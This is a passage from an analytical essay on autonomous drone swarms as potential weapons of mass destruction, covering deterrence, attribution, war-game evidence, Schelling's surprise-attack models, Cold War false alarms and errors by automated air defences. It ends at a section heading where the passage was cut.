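These weapons are hard to acquire for different reasons. Nuclear weapons need material that only large, expensive plants can produce. Drones need only ordinary parts, but a mass attack takes a great many drones. Biological weapons depend more on expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody. Chemical weapons harm only people near the place of release, so attacking a whole city would take a great deal of material. A cyber weapon takes skill to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Nobody yet knows how to make mirror bacteria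 or a general-purpose machine that builds things atom by atom.

Other candidate superweapons can be hard to control once used. Leaders can keep nuclear weapons locked up, but nobody can recall a missile after launch. A contagious disease could spread back to the attacker's own population, and wind can blow a chemical agent into the wrong neighbourhood. Computer code can also escape, as the Russian malware NotPetya did in 2017 when it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

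The owner of a swarm could set its size, area and shutdown time, which is more control than most other candidate superweapons allow. Kallenborn notes that a state might send a handful of drones as a warning or hundreds of thousands against a city. But an error shared across the swarm could undo that control, and nobody has yet tried to control thousands of autonomous drones in a battle. Atomically precise manufacturing might produce machines that copy themselves, and we can only guess whether anyone could stop them.

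**Detection.** Reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide, and instruments around the world pick up nuclear tests. A laboratory for biological weapons can look like one for medicines, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Chemical plants are larger and inspectors can visit them, though civilian industry uses many of the same chemicals. Cyber weapons are hard to detect because making them takes little more than computers and people.

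A factory for millions of drones would also be hard to hide, but its purpose would be easier to disguise because the same production line could make civilian or piloted drones. A large swarm is conspicuous during an attack. Kallenborn thinks most states would avoid using swarms for assassinations because they would alert the target and one captured drone might identify the sender. The signs that would reveal a programme for atomically precise manufacturing depend on how the technology ends up working.

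Kallenborn argues that swarms are easier to defend against than WMD and cites Bard College's count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. The number of products is weak evidence of how well they work. The study also cites a computer model in which eight drones were enough to overwhelm an American destroyer and score about four hits, although jamming could have reduced the number of hits considerably.

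For most people, the only protection from a nuclear explosion is to be far enough away or deep enough underground. Soldiers can carry masks and suits against chemical agents, but few civilians own them. Vaccines take months to develop and distribute, and people infected in a biological attack may not feel ill for days. It is unclear what would work against mirror bacteria, though some antibiotics might still kill them. To defend against cyberattacks, companies can repair software and keep backups, but many do so badly. Nobody can plan a defence against weapons from atomically precise manufacturing without some idea of what they would be.

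**Maturity.** Nine states have nuclear weapons. States built biological arsenals during the Cold War, and Syria's government used chemical weapons repeatedly in its civil war. States and criminals attack computer networks every day. Autonomous weapons are further along than mirror life or atomically precise manufacturing, because factories already make the drones and a few reported attacks may have been autonomous. But no army is known to have used a large autonomous swarm in combat.

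Swarms rank near the middle of the table on most counts, so the case for worrying about them more than the others has to be that someone is more likely to use them. One reason to think so, according to Kallenborn, is that treaties and strong taboos don't restrict swarms as they do chemical and biological weapons. A government could also buy drones for ordinary war and later decide to use them for a massacre, whereas a stockpile of nerve gas has no such ordinary use.

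### AI as guidance and as designer

AI can run inside a weapon, as in an autonomous drone, where a small program recognises targets and steers. It could also do the work of the scientists and engineers who develop weapons, and the resulting weapon, such as a new virus, might contain no AI.

The argument about AI as a designer rests on growth rates. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated in 2025 that the number of AI systems the same computers could run was growing about tenfold a year through better methods, and that the supply of computers for running them was growing 2.5-fold, for a combined growth of about 25-fold a year. If AI ever does as much research as all human scientists combined, total research effort would then grow at closer to the AI rate.

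Ten times more research brings less than ten times more progress, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold, roughly doubling every year, to fit a century of progress into ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

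One objection is that scientists also need laboratories, and more thinking cannot speed up an experiment that takes a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, replace some with simulations and eventually use robots to run many more. They think AI effort would grow enough even if physical limits meant it had to grow ten times as much.

How much AI would help someone build a particular weapon depends on what is holding that weapon back. Expertise is the main barrier to biological and cyber weapons, so an AI that supplied it would remove most of that barrier. Cyber weapons would probably come first, since AI can write and test them entirely on computers. Nuclear weapons also require nuclear material, which expertise alone does not produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about them because the industrial growth they expect would make many more warheads affordable.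 Atomically precise manufacturing probably depends on AI the most, because human scientists are not close to inventing it.

Of the candidate superweapons, drone swarms depend least on AI to design them. AI could help engineers make smaller and cheaper drones, and robots could build them faster. But basic software for guiding drones already exists, so swarms would remain a threat even if AI research stopped. Keeping the most capable AI models away from dangerous users, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, might stop a group that needed a model's help to create a disease. It would do much less to stop swarms, because a recognition program small enough to run on a cheap drone is also easy to copy.

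## Effects on deterrence

A state that is thinking of attacking weighs what it could gain against what the attack would cost and how the victim might respond. A simple inequality combines these. Attacking looks worthwhile if

s × G > C + a × P

G is the value of success and s is the chance of achieving it. C is what the attacker loses even if nobody retaliates, including the political damage from soldiers' deaths. P is the harm retaliation would do, and a is the chance of retaliation, which depends on whether the victim can tell who attacked and is willing to respond. Deterrence by denial lowers s, while deterrence by punishment keeps a × P high.

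Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success, and success is worth 100 to the attacker. The attacker loses 20 by attacking and another 200 if the target retaliates. If retaliation is 90% likely, the attacker can expect to gain 50 and lose 200, so it does not attack. If retaliation is only 10% likely, the expected loss falls to 40, so the attacker expects to gain more than it loses.

Autonomous weapons could change all of these numbers except perhaps the value of success. However, in research for the US Air Force, RAND found that a single technology typically contributes to a failure of deterrence without being the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen an existing problem.

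### Fewer soldiers at risk

Altmann and Sauer argue that sending machines instead of soldiers makes it politically easier to use force, especially in democracies. They think this would change little by itself, but they worry about weapons that also cost little and are hard to stop in swarms, because the combination gives an advantage to whoever attacks first.

Studies cited in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provide decent evidence that American presidents, security officials and the public are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But Lin-Greenberg thinks this literature pays too little attention to what happens after the drones are sent. If an enemy shoots down a drone, its owner has lost only a machine and has less reason to retaliate, so the crisis may end there.

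Two incidents in 2015 fit the idea that states retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crew. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. But losing a crew doesn't always lead to bombing. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

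Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew on board, so Lin-Greenberg ran seven war games that were identical except for the aircraft. The 28 players, all with military experience, formed teams of three to five and acted as American planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia fires a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and three lost an MC-12 aeroplane and its crew of four. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

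| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to recover the wreckage or bodies by force | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Talked of punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. Yet these teams worried about American credibility roughly as often as the others did. Most wanted to discourage another attack, but thought a protest or a show of force was enough.

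There were only seven games, but all three teams that lost a crew chose strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three teams that chose strikes would have been the three that lost a crew only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They too preferred a milder response when a drone was lost than when a crewed aircraft was. The difference remained even when the pilot survived, so it was not only a reaction to deaths.

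All the players were American, none had to answer to voters, and no opposing team could exploit their restraint. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about Lin-Greenberg's later book, describes the combined effect as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. According to Space Daily, the book describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder". The effect on the risk of a major war depends on how many more clashes drones cause and how much less likely each one is to escalate. If drones tripled the number of clashes, the overall risk would fall if each clash became a fifth as likely to grow into a war, but rise if each became only half as likely.

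The games also tested only how people react to losing a drone, and the Predator in the scenario was unarmed and remotely piloted. The results give no reason to expect a government to be more forgiving when an autonomous swarm kills people in its barracks than when soldiers do. Autonomous weapons might therefore calm disputes over surveillance flights and border patrols but still make a deliberate attack more tempting, since the attacker would risk none of its own soldiers.

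### Hiding who attacked

Deterrence by punishment depends on the victim being able to identify the attacker. A remotely piloted drone's radio signal can help the victim find the operator, but an autonomous drone need not send one. The origin of the drone's parts may not reveal who launched it either, since the Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia carried computers designed by an American company.

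A small attack can leave doubt about who was responsible. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked Russian bases in Syria. Russia captured several of them and said they had come from rebel territory. But Russia also hinted that a technologically advanced state had helped, and it remained unclear whether the attack had a sponsor.

Large attacks are much harder to disown than small ones. Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 drones and 99% of them explode or destroy themselves as planned. Investigators would still have 100 to examine for software, serial numbers and perhaps maps of the route. The attacker would also have had to buy or make 10,000 motors, batteries and warheads and move them within range. An aircraft that carried them would probably show up on radar, and a shipping container would leave records. Only a few governments could mount such an attack, and fewer would have a motive.

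An attack on Saudi Arabia in September 2019 suggests that identifying the attacker is often not the hardest part of deterrence. Drones and cruise missiles hit an oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly cut the country's oil output by about half. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility. Within days the Saudis displayed wreckage that they said was Iranian, and Britain, France and Germany soon blamed Iran as well. Iran denied responsibility, and no country bombed it. The United States imposed sanctions and sent more troops. Iran's denial may have given governments that did not want a war a reason to avoid one.

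Proxies weaken the threat of punishment more than silent drones do. Choussat expects that states might use indiscriminate drones as a cheap way to arm terrorist groups. Wreckage would show who made the drones, but several groups might own the same model, and the maker could say that someone had stolen or resold them. A government could also admit that the drones were its own but blame their autonomous software for the attack. That might be believable if one drone strayed over a border, but hardly if thousands arrived together.

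Some attackers would also be hard to punish even after the victim had identified them. A small group with no territory offers few targets for retaliation, so defence against it has to rely mostly on denial.

### Cheap mass as a defence

Cheap autonomous weapons help attackers, but they can also help a state deter an invasion by making it hopeless. The most discussed case is Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones in the air and at sea would delay the Chinese fleet for about a month while other forces arrived.

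A Chinese fleet invading Taiwan would be a good target for autonomous drones. It would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of open water, and large ships are slow and easier for software to recognise than a tank under trees. If the invasion depended on 100 landing ships, each ship took three hits to stop, and the fleet's defences destroyed nine out of ten drones, the defender would need about 3,000 drones. At $250,000 each, they would cost $750 million, less than a third of the price of a new American destroyer. However, China has practised using civilian ferries to carry troops, so the software would have to distinguish those ferries from ordinary traffic, or commanders would have to close the strait to all ships.

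Drones would strengthen a defence of Taiwan that might succeed without them. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese landing. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion in most runs, but their combined losses came to tens of thousands of troops, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. An American president might hesitate to accept such losses, and China might count on that hesitation. If drones could do part of the fighting, the United States could defend Taiwan with fewer casualties, which would make its promise to do so more credible. Uncrewed weapons are politically easier to use, and in this case that helps deterrence.

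Ukraine has shown that something like this can work at sea. In early 2024, its drone boats carrying explosives sank a missile ship, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks. Russia moved most of its larger ships from Crimea to a port farther east, and merchant ships have used Ukraine's ports without Russian permission since August 2023. Choussat writes that Russia has lost a third of its fleet to a country without a navy, but that figure matches Ukrainian claims about only the Black Sea Fleet.

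But missiles did much of the damage, including sinking the Black Sea Fleet's flagship in 2022, and people steered the drone boats over satellite links. China could try to jam or destroy such links, which is a reason to want autonomous boats around Taiwan. Ukraine's record does not show that autonomous boats would be as effective, however, and it is a record of denial during a war. The boats could not have deterred Russia's 2022 invasion because none of them had sunk a ship by then.

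China could also use large numbers of cheap drones. It dominates the world market for small civilian drones, and it could send swarms to exhaust Taiwan's air defences before any ship left port. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND report that identifies advantages for whoever builds the larger force. Armies could store robots for years, as they do missiles, and test them occasionally, so a larger force might cost less in total than a smaller, better one. The RAND report also describes possible software that would direct swarms of decoys to hide real forces. Both an invasion fleet and a defender could use such decoys.

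Planned weapons also deter less than weapons already delivered. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but had delivered only hundreds by then, according to press reports. A defence also deters only if the enemy knows about it. China can count launchers in satellite photographs, but the photographs don't show how good the software is. If Taiwan and the United States demonstrate their swarms, Chinese engineers can start working on ways to defeat them, but if the swarms stay secret, Chinese leaders may underestimate them and attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* raises the related danger that AI could change how states perceive the balance of power and so cause unintended escalation.

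### Swarms as a poor state's deterrent

Choussat thinks autonomous drones will change little between the great powers, which can already destroy each other. Weak states that want a weapon of mass destruction but cannot get a nuclear one would gain the most. Such a state could threaten to release a swarm over an enemy's city, and drones lying in wait afterwards could keep survivors from food and medical care for weeks. Choussat argues that this threat would deter better than chemical weapons or a disease. Chemical weapons frighten people enough to provoke massive retaliation but pose little threat to a whole city, while a disease acts too slowly and is hard to contain.

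A non-nuclear threat to a city can restrain a nuclear power. North Korea has kept thousands of guns and rocket launchers within reach of Seoul for decades. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor but held back, partly because it feared a war that would devastate Seoul. North Korea later built nuclear weapons at enormous expense, so its leaders evidently did not regard the artillery as a full substitute.

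Iran is a more recent and less encouraging example for weak states. It had large stocks of drones and missiles that could reach the cities of the Gulf, but the United States and Israel attacked it anyway in 2026, which shows that owning many drones does not make a country safe from nuclear powers. However, Iran's Shahed drones are not the weapon Choussat describes, and the Emirates reported stopping more than nine in ten of them. A swarm that defenders could not stop might have been a stronger deterrent.

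A weak state would struggle to threaten a distant enemy with small drones because something has to carry them there, whereas North Korea's guns can reach Seoul from where they stand. The 200,000 drones in Aguirre's estimate would fill about 70 shipping containers if each were the size of a packed FPV drone, and fewer if they were smaller. The weak state could try to hide the containers in the enemy's ports in advance, but a threat deters only if the enemy knows about it. Once the enemy knew, it would search its ports, and finding a single container could be grounds for war. Submarines don't have this problem because a rival can know they exist without being able to search the ocean for them. A neighbour's city, or the city of a nearby ally of the nuclear power, would be a far easier target for the drones.

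The weak state might not carry out the threat. If it killed 100,000 people in an American city, the United States could destroy its government and much of the country, with or without nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect to survive a crisis would be foolish to invite that, but those whose capital is about to fall have little left to lose. The threat is therefore believable as a response to an invasion meant to overthrow the regime, and much less believable as a response to sanctions, a naval blockade or a limited airstrike. A weak state's nuclear threats have the same problem to some degree, but a few tests can prove that a bomb works. Nobody can test a swarm on a city, so the enemy may hope that its defences or a software fault would stop most of the drones.

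Ending such an attack would also be hard. A government under attack has little reason to give in unless doing so stops the killing, and drones that do not receive radio signals cannot be ordered to stop. After launch, the weak state would lose most of its bargaining power and still face retaliation.

### What machines do to signals

During a crisis, states try to show what they will fight for and where they will stop. They move ships, put troops in exposed places or fire a warning shot. Soldiers in danger make a threat more believable because their government could not easily ignore their deaths. In other wargames by Lin-Greenberg, players could choose between a B-2 bomber and an uncrewed version. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game". Many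 teams asked to send both, one to show resolve and the other to show capability.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game set in a future in which China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it. All sides have AI and autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve, and the speed of the machines then led to unintended escalation.

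The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's results. The RAND team concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment to protect them. These conclusions are hypotheses, because they come from one exploratory game with no comparison group. The safety-catch signal may also work less well in reality, where a rival cannot see a software setting and would have to believe an announcement.

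The RAND team also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of restraint. If a warship fired a warning shot across the bow of an approaching boat, a human captain would probably recognize the warning and turn away. A drone boat whose software classes any gunfire as an attack would fire back, and the warship's crew would conclude that the other side wanted a fight. Programmers can write a rule for warning shots, but they cannot foresee every gesture people might improvise in a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford, told Futurism that AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation". She was describing AI systems that advise on strategy in games, which are quite different from the small programs that steer weapons.

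Unpredictable machines could also make leaders more careful. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, examined this in the 2019 article "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an abstract of a talk on the same subject, says the analysis focuses on two features of autonomous weapons, which are that they can act faster and that people control fewer of their choices. Grauer (2020) summarises the argument in *Article Review 137*: speed could tempt a state to strike first, but doubts about its own weapons, or fear of how enemy weapons were programmed to respond, could hold it back.

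That restraint lasts only as long as leaders distrust autonomous weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people overrate a new technology at first, then trust it too little even after it has improved. In the first phase, leaders might attack because they overestimate their own swarms, or hold back because they overestimate the enemy's. Horowitz says there is still no good evidence on how AI affects stability between nuclear powers, and that there are sound arguments on both sides.

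Handing a decision to a machine can also make a threat more believable. An enemy knows that a government threatening a ruinous war may back down when the time comes, and automatic retaliation would remove that possibility. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people would decide whether to launch, and others that a computer would launch automatically if it detected NATO forces intervening.

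Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The members of parliament did not find it more believable on average, but they were nine points more likely to support backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates and so become more cautious. The result for the public is fairly solid, but the one for politicians is weak. About 50 politicians read each version, so a gap of nine points could easily arise by chance.

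Participants also knew from the scenario that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, and it could not show its software without revealing weaknesses. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a fake system would bring the same benefit without the danger of an accidental launch. Horowitz argues that leaders usually want to preserve their freedom to act, so a rival may doubt that they would give up control.

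With conventional weapons, some automatic responses would be easier to prove than others. A state could line its border with autonomous guns that fire at any vehicle that crosses, and a doubtful neighbour could send an empty truck to find out. An automatic swarm attack on a city could not be tested this way, so the neighbour would have to rely on the owner's claim.

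## How automated forces could turn a crisis into a war

An automatic response can deter an attack, but it can also start a fight when nobody has attacked. Altmann and Sauer describe how this could happen if two rivals sent autonomous swarms to the same place during a crisis.

### Two swarms in a crisis

Suppose two countries think war may be close, and each has a swarm patrolling the same stretch of border. Each side's software watches the other's drones for signs of an attack. The fighting could then start in five steps:

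1. Sunlight glints off a drone, and the other side's software mistakes it for the flame of a rocket. A sudden turn or a malfunction could have the same effect.
2. The software has a fraction of a second to dodge or shoot. Its programmers knew that a swarm that waits might lose its drones before using them, so they told it to shoot.
3. The other swarm is now under real attack, and it shoots back.
4. The return fire looks like proof that the first alarm was correct, so more drones join in.
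5. The supervisors find out when the fight is already under way.

Two drones 500 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 100 kilometres an hour, meet in nine seconds. A supervisor would have less time than that to notice the problem, understand it and stop the swarm. Even if one side's supervisor managed it, the other side's swarm would still be shooting.

Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test such an encounter beforehand. An army can practise against an imitation of the enemy's swarm, but not against the software the enemy actually uses. They also accept that the spiral could occur only if both sides had autonomous weapons.

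This standoff could lead to war in two ways. Leaders might order an attack because they fear one, or the software might start fighting without an order. Better software would make accidents rarer, but it would not reduce leaders' fear and could increase it by making a surprise attack more likely to succeed.

### Striking for fear of being struck

The economist Thomas Schelling compared surprise attack to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, perhaps in self-defence.

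Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, worked out when two rational opponents in this position would attack. A simplified version of his condition is that a side strikes first if

p × S > F

Here p is that side's estimate of the chance that the other is about to attack, S is what it loses if the enemy strikes first, and F is what it loses if it strikes first itself. The formula treats peace as a loss of zero. Striking looks better than waiting when p is above the threshold, F/S.

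| | F | S | Strike if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise gives a small advantage | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Swarms make surprise more effective | 30 | 100 | 30% |

A new weapon could start a war between leaders who have not become any more aggressive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president thinks there is a 40% chance of an attack. Without swarms, the president faces an expected loss of 20 from waiting and a loss of 40 from striking, and so waits. Swarms raise the expected loss from waiting to 40 and reduce the loss from striking to 30, so the president strikes.

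Swarms might not change the numbers in this direction. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, expects swarms to create more situations in which nuclear-armed powers must use their weapons or lose them. That is plausible if a swarm can destroy aircraft on the ground or blind an air defence system in the first few minutes. But if both sides keep thousands of cheap drones in hundreds of places, a first strike would destroy only a few. S would then be close to F, and the threshold close to 100%.

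Schelling also found that fear sets in suddenly, not gradually, between two opponents who calculate correctly. In his model, each side has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is below a certain threshold for both, neither attacks, however long they spend thinking about what the other thinks. If it is even slightly above the threshold for one side, both attack. The endangered side strikes to protect itself, and its opponent, foreseeing this, tries to strike as well. Near the threshold, a small piece of bad news could therefore turn a tense peace into a war.

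### Setting the trigger

When people might shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation, each person's fear can make the other more afraid and so more likely to shoot. Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) that a warning system can create the same cycle even if its owners are perfectly rational. He was writing about radar and bombers, but his analysis also applies to swarms of autonomous weapons.

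Any warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one. A commander who grows more worried will accept less evidence before responding, which means fewer missed attacks and more false alarms. The rival is then more likely to be attacked by mistake, so it has a reason to make its own system more sensitive too.

Suppose a swarm opens fire by mistake in 1 of every 100,000 encounters on a cautious setting, and in 1 of every 1,000 on a quick-to-fire setting. If both sides switch to the quick-to-fire setting, the chance that an encounter starts a fight by accident rises from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 500. Both sides are then in more danger, even though each made a sensible decision given what the other was doing.

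Both sides would gain by agreeing to use less sensitive settings. Schelling doubted that they could enforce such a deal, because the settings are largely decisions about how long to wait and how sure to be, which an opponent cannot observe. He suggested that a rich country might even benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system. A deal would be at least as hard to enforce for a swarm, because its owner can change the setting with a software update.

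### Software that reacts to software

Two programs can also produce a result that neither owner wanted, even if both work as designed. Altmann and Sauer mention a biology textbook that reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price just below a competitor's, while the competitor's program set its price about 27% above the first seller's. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they raised both prices by roughly a quarter each round. Nobody bought the book at that price, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

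Swarms could escalate in the same way. If each side's software answers every attacking drone with two of its own, one stray drone brings two in reply, then four, then eight, and the tenth reply is 1,024 drones. At ten seconds per reply, this takes less than two minutes. In general, if one side answers each drone with *a* drones and the other with *b*, the fight grows when a × b is more than 1 and dies out when it is less. One cautious side can therefore stop the spiral. If one side sends two drones for each attacker but the other sends only 0.4 on average, each full round is 20% smaller than the last. But the cautious side would have to accept being outnumbered, which is hard in a crisis.

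The most common comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the official investigation. A fund manager's program sold about 35,000 futures contracts in 13 minutes. These were agreements to trade later at a fixed price, linked to the S&P 500 share index. Other automatic traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, and the price kept falling.

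At 2:45 pm, a safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. According to FIA, a futures industry association, this kind of pause gives new buyers time to place orders. The price steadied and then rose, even though the fund manager's program kept selling for nearly six more minutes. Regulators later introduced similar "circuit breakers" for individual shares.

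Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war" and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests giving military AI a similar mechanism. But an exchange can stop all traders at once, while a government can pause only its own swarm, which will probably be destroyed if the enemy's swarm keeps shooting. Military strikes also can't be undone the way exchanges cancelled thousands of the most abnormal trades after the flash crash.

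In other respects, the comparison with automated trading overstates the likelihood of a flash war. A trading program can place new orders all day, but a drone has one battery and usually one warhead, so a fight between swarms ends when the drones run out. The fight can spread further only if people have connected the swarms to missiles or other forces that also respond automatically.

It is also unclear how much fast trading programs were to blame for the 2010 crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. The crash is better evidence that automation can worsen a shock than that it can start one. For swarms, the shock might be an aggressive patrol that a commander ordered.

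### False alarms that people caught

During the Cold War, early-warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms of nuclear attack. In 1960, echoes from the moon set off a missile attack warning at an American radar in Greenland. The best-documented cases are from 1979 and 1980, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collects declassified documents about them.

On 9 November 1979, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. In a second call, Brzezinski was told the number was 2,200. He was about a minute from telephoning the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display. By then ten fighters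 had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros in routine messages to twos, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the sensors had detected nothing.

In these cases, officers recognised the error by comparing one source with others, which software could also do. If a camera and a radar each give a false alarm once in 1,000 encounters, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong at once only once in a million encounters. A swarm that fired only when both detected an attack would fire by mistake far less often, but it might respond too late to a real attack.

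Other errors are harder to catch with a rule. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. Horowitz worries that an officer who trusted the machine more would not have questioned it. Psychologists call the tendency to trust machines too much automation bias.

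The Cold War record is only partly reassuring. After the false alarms of 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that more were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent a disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. He argues that if one of the alarms had come during a serious confrontation or a Soviet missile test, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert by raising their own, an unnamed official could only express hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

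### Mistakes by automated air defences

During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that in the first case, in March, the battery's software classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, but British investigators also criticised the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the crew's training. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. On 2 April, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

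The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries fired at only nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone. Two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, which is the 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. The board recommended giving operators more control.

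A third incident in the same war was closer to the swarm scenario. FlightGlobal also reports that a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at the radar. Each side's defensive action looked like an attack to the other, even though both belonged to the same armed forces.

People were involved in all these decisions, so none of them shows what happens when machines act alone. CNAS (2017) attributes the two Patriot shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. But these cases do show that a person at the controls is weak protection if that person has only a few seconds to decide and has learned to trust the screen. Kuwait's air defences made a similar mistake in March 2026, when they shot down three American fighters during Iran's attacks. Kuwait and the United States are partners and had good reason to accept that it was an accident,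 but rivals in a crisis would be much more suspicious.

### How rare errors add up

A weapon that almost never makes a mistake can still make one if it has enough chances. If the probability of a false trigger in one encounter is q, the chance of at least one in n independent encounters is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a false trigger once in 100,000 encounters, the chance grows as follows:

| Encounters | Chance of at least one false trigger |
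|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

If two rivals' swarms met 100 times a day, they would reach 10,000 encounters in just over three months. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues expect more low-level clashes between strong rivals, which would add to the number of encounters.

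The calculation's weakest assumption is that every encounter carries the same small risk. The software is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, a problem that Colijn and Podar (2025) also raise in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Crises are unusual almost by definition, and drones may fly closer together, turn more sharply and face more jamming than they did in any test. If the error rate rose to 1 in 1,000, just 100 encounters would carry about a 10% chance of a false trigger.

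Errors may also come in clusters, because copies of the same program tend to fail together. A faulty update might cause swarms along an entire border to open fire on the same evening. The government on the other side would find this much harder to dismiss as an accident than a single stray shot.

People make mistakes too, and Horowitz notes that some deaths happen because soldiers are tired, angry or badly trained. If human crews in the same position would open fire by mistake more often than once in 100,000 encounters, replacing them with machines would reduce the number of accidents. The machines could still be more dangerous overall if each accident escalated faster and left people less chance to stop it.

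### Would an accidental clash become a war?

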